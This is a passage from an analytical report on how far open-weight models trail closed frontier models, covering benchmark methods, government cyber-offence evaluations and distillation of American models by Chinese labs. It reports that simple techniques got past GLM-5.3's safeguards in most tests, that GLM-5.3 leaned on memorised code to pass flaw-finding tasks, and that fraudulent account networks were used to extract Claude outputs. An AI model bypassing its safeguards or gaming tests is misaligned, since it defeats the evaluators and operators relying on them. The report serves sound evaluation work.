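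In the summer, CAISI tested a second Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which had come out 187 days earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Cloutier and colleagues compared the two models on four tests of work by AI agents, such as software engineering and web research, and found that GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2, also after six months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different scale, based on data from the evaluation group METR. METR times how long skilled people need for various tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If the best closed model can handle 12-hour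 tasks, the best open-weight model can handle tasks of about seven hours.

Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The report's estimate of the lag is still slightly longer than Epoch AI's.

| Source | Date | Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Lag |
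|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best available, since 2023 | ECI | 3.5 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests in five fields, some private | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best available, since January | ECI | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months at release |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months at release |
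| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Tests in four fields, one private | About 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Time taken to overtake Opus 4.5 on agent tests | 4.8 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Leading models | METR task lengths | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 175 days at release |

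Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model in early December, so a company that would run only American models was nearly six months behind the closed frontier. That was about three months further behind than a company willing to run Kimi.

Many outsiders can't run the best open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (learned numbers), which need three terabytes of memory even at one byte each. According to Mozilla, the best model that fitted on one server in September scored ten points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that fitted on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. A criminal with one gaming computer is therefore much further behind than the table suggests.

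### When a model counts as having caught up

Epoch AI's figures for May 2026, a gap of four months and an average of 8 ECI points, seem inconsistent. Epoch later estimated that the top ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closing an 8-point gap takes nearly seven months. Epoch also likens the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

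Most of the difference comes from a lenient rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark results. The open-weight model counts as level with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can count as level. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

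Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, with a plausible range of about 148 to 159. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi K2.6 had not caught up under the strict rule, but it could count as level under the lenient one.

The lenient rule is a reasonable way to check whether test results distinguish the two models, but it makes the lag look shorter when data are poor. With fewer test results, the plausible ranges are wider, so more open-weight models count as level. Six months is the better estimate for someone who needs a replacement at least as good as the model they have lost.

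### Public tests and private ones

One 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI also says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Training a model on similar tasks can raise those scores, as can accidentally including the test questions in its training data. Distillation from closed models may also contribute to the uneven results.

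The two open-weight models that CAISI tested show the same pattern. The table gives the percentage scores in its July report.

| Test | Type of task | Questions | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Advanced school mathematics | Public | 96.4 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science, multiple choice | Public | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
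| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | Public | 73.5 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real software | Public | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | Private | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by about 5 points on GPQA-Diamond and by 34 on PortBench. Secrecy can't explain all of the difference between these gaps, because the tests also differ in other ways. GPQA-Diamond consists of single questions, and most of the models had so little room to improve that the test could barely separate them. PortBench requires long, practical work, and even the best model failed about a fifth of it.

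SWE-Bench Verified is a better comparison because it also tests practical programming. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by only about 7 points on it. The gap was much larger on the private test, which covers roughly similar work. However, V4 Pro also did badly on a public set of hacking challenges, so it doesn't do well on every test its developers could have studied.

Private tests can exaggerate the gap too. Many testers run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies so that the test questions don't leak, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. Some developers of closed models have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. The true lag on unfamiliar work is probably longer than the public tests suggest, but may be shorter than eight to ten months.

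### Developers' own scores and the choice of tasks

Developers' own figures give some of the shortest lags. In DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7, which was also two months old, and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

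A developer can get such a result from accurate scores by choosing which tests to report. V4 Pro is about level with the frontier on school mathematics, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond.

The measured gap also depends on which tasks independent testers choose. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, scored higher than Fable 5 on the agent tests that Cloutier and colleagues used. On the index Raschka used, it was 95 days behind the frontier at release, level with a model older than Fable 5. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 almost matched GPT-5.6 Sol on computer terminal tasks, scoring 88.3 against 88.8. On professional work graded by experts, it trailed Fable 5 by 92 rating points, a gap at which Fable 5 would win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. Most of Mozilla's comparisons of this kind rely on vendors' own tests.

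Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because public benchmarks are easy to train for. An office that lost access to Fable 5 and switched to Kimi K3 might therefore notice a decline that the benchmark scores did not predict.

Downloadable models may lag further behind on skills that developers have paid less attention to. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag in cybersecurity.

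### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI's eight-month estimate is the longest for a leading model in 2026. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic and has an interest in showing that American models are well ahead. That is a reason to look closely at the method, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

One objection is that CAISI chose the tests and built some of them itself, including PortBench. CAISI says it fixed its set of tests in advance and did not pick them by their results. That would prevent it from dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well, but it could still have chosen, from the start, kinds of work at which American models are strong. However, V4 Pro also fell well behind GPT-5.5 on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test run by an outside foundation, scoring 46 per cent against 79.

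CAISI might also have run the Chinese models badly. It ran them on rented servers with the developers' recommended settings, and it reproduced the developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2 it also reproduced a mathematics score and used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests, without which the results were 5 to 10 per cent lower. These checks are reassuring about short questions but less so about PortBench, where a model has to use tools over a long session and a different kind of fault could appear.

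For the longer tasks, CAISI gave every model the same simple software for using tools and the same limit on how much text it could process. This makes the comparison fair, but a model that works better with its own developer's tools, or needs more text to reach an answer, will score below its potential. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably for such reasons. The limits affected closed models too, so it is hard to say whether they lengthened or shortened the lag.

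In July, CAISI turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure everything the models could do. Ordinary customers get the models with those filters on, so for some sensitive work the gap between what they can buy and what they can download is smaller than CAISI measured.

The hardest objection to answer is that the formula gives each model a single ability for every kind of task. If V4 Pro's odds of solving a task were always a twelfth of GPT-5.5's, it could not have tied with GPT-5.5 on PUMaC 2024 while falling so far behind on PortBench. The score is also an equally weighted average over five fields, and different weights would give a different lag. CAISI says it chose the formula because it is simple and predicts results well. That is a fair defence of using it to rank models, but the eight-month lag won't apply to every kind of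 work.

CAISI's two assessments also found different lags, about eight months for V4 Pro in the spring and about six months for GLM-5.2 in June. The tests are good evidence that estimates of two or three months are too low for unfamiliar, practical work, but weaker evidence for any exact number.

### Models that developers have not released

All these estimates start from the day a closed model became available, but its developer had it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues say that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 on Raschka's index 175 days after that release. If the assumption is right, Anthropic had by then had the capability for 289 days.

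Open-weight developers also spend time testing finished models, so the lag would be less than 289 days if measured from the end of training on both sides. Those developers' training dates are mostly unknown, but the lag would probably still be longer than 175 days, because Anthropic and OpenAI are thought to test for longer than their Chinese competitors.

Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag may be too low because closed developers sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial reasons. A model can't get an ECI score without enough public results, so a withheld model could be far ahead without affecting the published lag.

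Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because CAISI tested it while Anthropic was limiting it to selected partners. It scored nearly 9 points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, but about the same on PortBench and slightly lower on GPQA-Diamond. Including it would therefore have lengthened the overall lag only moderately. Its clearest lead over public models was in turning software flaws into working attacks.

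The published lag is the right starting point for someone who loses access to a model already on sale, because they never had the hidden models. It is too short for a government that wants to know how far ahead its own companies are, because it leaves out the hidden models.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended a straight line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the same company's Progress Index.

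Dborin did not take the forecast seriously. When he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The fall in the headline index therefore did not mean that downloadable models were catching up in general.

Cloutier and colleagues see a clear improvement across three periods, with open-weight models catching up twice as fast in each period as in the one before. They measure how long an open-weight model took to match the first important closed model of each period. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. In the latest period, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, but GLM-5.2 took six months to match GPT-5.2, which is 70 per cent of DeepSeek's time rather than half. Two or three cases per period are also too few to establish a rule.

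Other evidence suggests that downloadable models are falling further behind. Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that CAISI's May results showed the gap widening. In the analysis of public and private benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, but this is weak evidence of a trend because four months is well within the earlier estimate's confidence interval and Epoch had also changed its method.

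The gap in points also changes quickly. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model was 9 points behind in mid-June and 3 points behind on 1 September. By early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Changes to the index may explain some of the increase. But new closed models, including Fable 5.2, also came out in November, and a single release can reverse months of apparent narrowing.

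In Mozilla's figures, the task length of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. This could happen, but extending a trend can be misleading. Dborin's line was no less precise and was wrong within six months.

Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, describes open-weight models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed developers keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull further ahead in some areas by training directly on feedback from their users, which publishers of downloadable models mostly don't receive. The evidence fits a lag that has varied between about four and eight months since the start of 2026, with no reliable trend. Public tests fit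 the lower end of that range and private tests the upper end.

### What would settle the size and the trend

The most useful evidence would come from a large set of private tests kept unchanged for several years. An independent body would run every major open-weight and closed model on them within days of release, with enough computing time for each model to do its best. To keep the tests private, it would have to run open-weight models on its own servers and get closed developers to promise not to keep the questions. The tests would also need many tasks that no current model can do, or the best models would soon reach the maximum score.

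Testers could remove much of the remaining confusion by publishing the lag under both a strict and a lenient rule for catching up, as Epoch AI did in May, and by averaging it over every day of the year. Because a new open-weight leader appears every few months, a year of data would include only a handful of catch-ups, so it would probably take two or three years to distinguish a four-month lag from a five-month one.

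Measuring the hidden part of the lead would require developers to disclose when their models finished training and let an outside body test them at that point. CAISI already tests some models before release, so American companies would mostly need to publish the dates and scores.

Fable 5.2 offers an earlier test. It came out on 9 November 2026 and led Raschka's index with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. An open-weight model should match that score by the middle of January 2027 if the lag is about two months, in March if it is four months, and in July if it is eight. CAISI could run the same comparison on PortBench. If an open-weight model matched Fable 5.2 on the public index in January but was still far behind on PortBench in the summer, the short lags measured on public tests would mostly reflect training for those tests. If it matched Fable 5.2 on both by March, eight months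 would be too long an estimate even for private tests.

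## How far downloadable models trail the frontier in cybersecurity

The American government justified the June order by citing hacking ability, so hacking tests are the most direct check on whether the order withheld something people could not get elsewhere. In June, downloadable models matched Anthropic's Mythos models at finding some software flaws but were far behind at turning those flaws into attacks. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which breaks into simulated company networks about as well as Mythos 5.

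### British and American tests of GLM-5.2

AISI based its July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, ranging from problems for people with little security knowledge to eight that need an expert. The second is a set of "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines and divides the attack into 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours in total.

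On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the headline estimate less well. On the short tasks, it matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older. But on The Last Ones it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was behind the frontier in hacking ability even when new, so V4 Pro's lag on long attacks was more than seven months. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long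 plan.

The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt, but this would help only if some attempts got past the point where the model usually stalls.

A four-month lag can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps AISI had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 matched only models released before those jumps. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, while Mythos Preview, only two months newer than Opus 4.6, scored 57.2 per cent. AISI left open whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

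### Kimi K3 and the American models without their filters

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, and the British and American institutes tested it together. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The test gives the model each flaw, so it measures the ability to build attacks rather than to find flaws. It scores how powerful an attack the model can build, and at the highest level the attacker can run any code on the target.

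The table combines results from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the more exact scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks at the highest level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
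| Step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the American models. The 76.2 per cent is therefore the group's average, not a score for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in particular. It is well above the 57.2 per cent that CAISI had recorded for Mythos Preview, so the group probably included newer models. Changes in the test set-up may explain a little of the difference, since GLM-5.2's score also rose by three points.

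The later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed, so reaching step 17 does not mean that Kimi K3 was halfway to a successful attack. Still, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts in May. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in three.

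An attacker may not need a reliable model. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. However, The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, an early failure could alert the owner and spoil later attempts.

As in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without the filters applied to ordinary customers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The table therefore compares what Kimi K3 would do for any user with what the American models could do for someone who had got past their filters.

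A spy who stole the weights of one of those American models would have roughly the ability shown in the last column, and an approved security company might too, if the developer gave it a version without filters. A criminal with an ordinary subscription would have much less, because the filters should block requests to build an attack. For that criminal, Kimi K3, at 32.2 per cent, could be more useful than a closed model that scores 76.2 per cent in the laboratory but blocks those requests, in which case closing hosted access would take away little.

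The June order matters much more if attackers can bypass the filters, as officials feared they could with Fable 5. An attacker who could do so and then had to switch from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 would have become much less capable of building attacks. The July results support the government's view of how much capability attackers would have gained if the safeguards had failed completely, but they provide no evidence that the method Amazon reported would have caused such a failure.

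### Claims that Chinese models had matched Mythos

Claims that downloadable models had matched the frontier in cybersecurity began during the shutdown. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that security researchers had found GLM-5.2 equal to Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. The security company Semgrep said GLM-5.2 had beaten Opus 4.8 in some tests. Axios reported that GLM-5.2 could match models like Opus 4.8 at working as an agent.

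The headline greatly overstated the researchers' finding, which is compatible with GLM-5.2's low score on ExploitBench. The researchers compared how well models found flaws, whereas ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw and tests how well it can exploit it. The security experts who criticised the June order were also talking mainly about finding flaws. They were probably right that downloadable models could already do much of that work, but Mythos Preview was better at building attacks.

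Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights after about two weeks of safety testing. The company said the model's coding and cybersecurity skills were almost as good as those of the best publicly available American models, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). This claim did not extend to Mythos 5, which the public could not use.

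GLM-5.3 reportedly beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym test. It did worse than Western models on other security tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai also said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity.

CyberGym mostly tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw by making a program crash, which is easier than discovering a serious new one. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that when CyberGym's developers checked 759 crashes by hand, they confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. A lead on CyberGym is therefore weak evidence that GLM-5.3 was better at hacking overall.

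Anthropic made the strongest claim of parity. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models able to build complete attacks, as Mythos Preview could, "have now arrived". The House committee chairmen later cited this finding. Abdullahi (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a near match for Mythos Preview in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

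Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic benefits if people regard downloadable competitors as dangerous. But it had much less to gain from admitting that a free model was close to a product it had kept from the public, so that finding is more credible.

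Other testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a large improvement. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. Japan's AI safety institute found it more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Neither finding shows how close GLM-5.3 was to Mythos Preview.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model completed three at least once and refused none, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). Closed models began to make similar progress with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports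 that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

Irregular also found that tests using public software can overstate a model's skill. It added flaws to open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which makes it possible to spot a change without much skill at analysing software. Closed models do this too, so memory may inflate all the scores without much changing the gap between closed and downloadable models.

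### Epoch AI's estimate

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier in cybersecurity by six to seven months, using a cybersecurity-only version of its capabilities index. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks (Ho, 2026, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*). GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model.

It is unclear whether that estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with Mythos Preview. Barry says GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had stood "6–7 months earlier". If he is counting back from its announcement in August, it matched the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote on 23 October that it scored about the same as the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago". That would be late March to late April, a period that includes Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview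 on 7 April. The later dates fit Anthropic's tests better, but they don't show that the two models scored equally.

Other estimates of the lag are similar. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and found that open models were about 5.7 months behind (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). The newest models it tested were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, so its estimate predates the April jump. The nonprofit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

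GLM-5.3 can also do serious damage without matching Mythos Preview. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. This shows that users cannot safely wait for an open-weight model to equal Mythos before installing updates faster, although the test did not show that GLM-5.3 could find the flaws without the published fixes.

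### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

On 8 December, AISI reported that an open-weight model had directly matched Mythos 5 for the first time. AISI had built new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. Doing Life is a small company network with basic protections, such as antivirus software on every machine. In the advanced version, the model starts outside the network without a password. Zero Energy is harder still, because its designers did not plant a way in. The table uses the figures in Faisal (2026), *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

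| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 succeeded; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 succeeded | None succeeded; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 succeeded | 0 of 12 succeeded |

Ten attempts are too few to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The average number of steps completed is better evidence that the models are close, because it includes progress made in failed attempts. The tie on Zero Energy is weaker evidence, because two models that differ a lot in ability can both fail a test that is too hard for them.

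AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplies it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. For this kind of work, anyone who can run or rent Kimi K3.1 Pro now has roughly the capabilities of Mythos 5 without its safeguards.

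Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and 211 days after it announced Mythos Preview. Both gaps are within AISI's range of four to seven months. The June order lasted 18 days. If it had stayed in force, it could have delayed access to this particular ability by 145 days for people who download their models.

The result also helps answer the question AISI left open in July. Ho estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in closed models. If open-weight models had followed that trend four to seven months behind, they would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which Ho found to be only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so it apparently made much of the same jump, at least in attacks on simulated networks.

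Parity in other kinds of hacking is less certain. AISI did not test Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to build attacks from software flaws, a skill in which Kimi K3 was far behind in July. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in that skill, but the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic. None of these studies shows a single open-weight model matching Mythos 5 at both building attacks and breaking into networks.

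Closed frontier models have meanwhile improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Astra models can find a way into a network even when its designers know of none, so a downloadable equivalent would be more dangerous than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Tests that could settle the question

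Testers could run Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and the new ranges alongside Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and name every model. They should test the closed models with safeguards on, to show what ordinary customers lose under a restriction, and with safeguards off, to show what someone who bypassed the filters could have had.

Testers would need more attempts to detect small differences between models. They would need about 80 with each model to distinguish reliably between success rates of 20 and 40 per cent. At around $42 each, 80 runs of Kimi would cost a few thousand dollars, though failed runs may cost more than successful ones.

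The testers should also vary each model's limit on tokens, the small units of text that models process. GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks of about three hours with two million tokens and tasks of more than ten hours with ten million. AISI found that performance on The Last Ones was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. A fair comparison would give the models equal money as well as equal tokens, because a cheap open-weight model can make many more attempts for the same money.

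Testing models on flaws in software that has never been public would reduce the advantage they get from memory. Testers could also see whether an open-weight model solves Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra was available by 23 October 2026, so if open-weight models trail by no more than seven months, one should solve it by late May 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. If none has solved Zero Energy by the end of that year, Kimi K3.1 Pro's quick match with Mythos 5 will look more like an exception.

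The most useful test, and the hardest to build, would use a network monitored by human defenders. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 may reach the same step in an attack when nobody responds to alarms, but one could be much better at avoiding detection. If defenders caught the two models equally often, there would be a much stronger case that restricting Mythos 5 no longer keeps this ability from attackers.

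## Whether rivals need access to American models to catch up

Chinese companies build most of the strongest downloadable models. If learning from the American models they can query helps them do this faster, cutting off their access should slow them down and delay what everyone else can download; otherwise it won't. American developers have published strong evidence of copying on a large scale, but nobody has measured how many months the copying saves.

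### How distillation works

A laboratory that wants to distil a rival's model needs access to it. Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese laboratories therefore go through resellers, who spread the traffic over many fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers.

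The laboratory then sends thousands of variations of a prompt that exercises one skill, such as analysing data. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways to use the stronger "teacher" model:

- It can produce worked examples for the student to imitate.
- It can write out its reasoning, so that the student learns the steps as well as the result.
- It can remove errors and duplicates from the student's other training data.
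- It can mark the student's own attempts at a problem.

To train on worked examples, the laboratory adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable. It goes through each answer word by word (strictly, token by token) and reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ ln p(next word of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the answer so far)

A word that the student model gives a 10 per cent chance adds 2.3 to the loss, but only 0.5 once training raises that chance to 60 per cent. After training on billions of words, the student tends to answer as the teacher model would, even on many questions outside the training data.

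A teacher model can also mark a student model's many attempts at a problem. Training then strengthens whatever led to high marks, a method called reinforcement learning. The teacher doesn't need to be strong to check a sum, but CNAS points out that it must be very capable to judge whether a large program still works after the student has converted it to another programming language.

### What transfers and what does not

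Some skills transfer much better than others when one model trains on another's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 model with smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family trained on R1's answers. The table gives scores in per cent. Active parameters are those the model uses for each word.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition problems) | GPQA (graduate science) |
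|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The small student kept 86 per cent of its teacher's score on MATH. On GPQA, where guessing would get about 25 per cent, it kept very little of the teacher's advantage.

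A Chinese laboratory can avoid the size problem by training a very large model, but Epoch AI describes other limits to distillation. Distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, which would fit the longer lags found on private tests. Models also usually need a lot of their own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, so the laboratory still has to build practice environments and pay for the computing.

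Kimi K3 was much weaker at building cyberattacks than at general work. The Decoder suggests this may be because Anthropic's filters block most requests for cyberattacks, which would have left Moonshot with few such answers to train on. Yet within four months Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated networks. Unless Moonshot found a way past the filters, it did not need examples of hacking from American models to reach that level. Better general programming skill, some of it perhaps distilled from those models, may have been enough.

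### The evidence of copying

Reuters reported on 12 February 2026 that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek in a memo of trying to "free-ride" on American models (*OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation*). According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access those models.

Anthropic has published more numbers. Its February account covers DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax. Tom's Hardware reported Anthropic's later letter to senators about Alibaba, and *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) gives Anthropic's September figure for Moonshot. The last column is based on researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens, on the assumption that exchanges were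 equally long in every campaign.

| Developer | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million | 32–85 billion |
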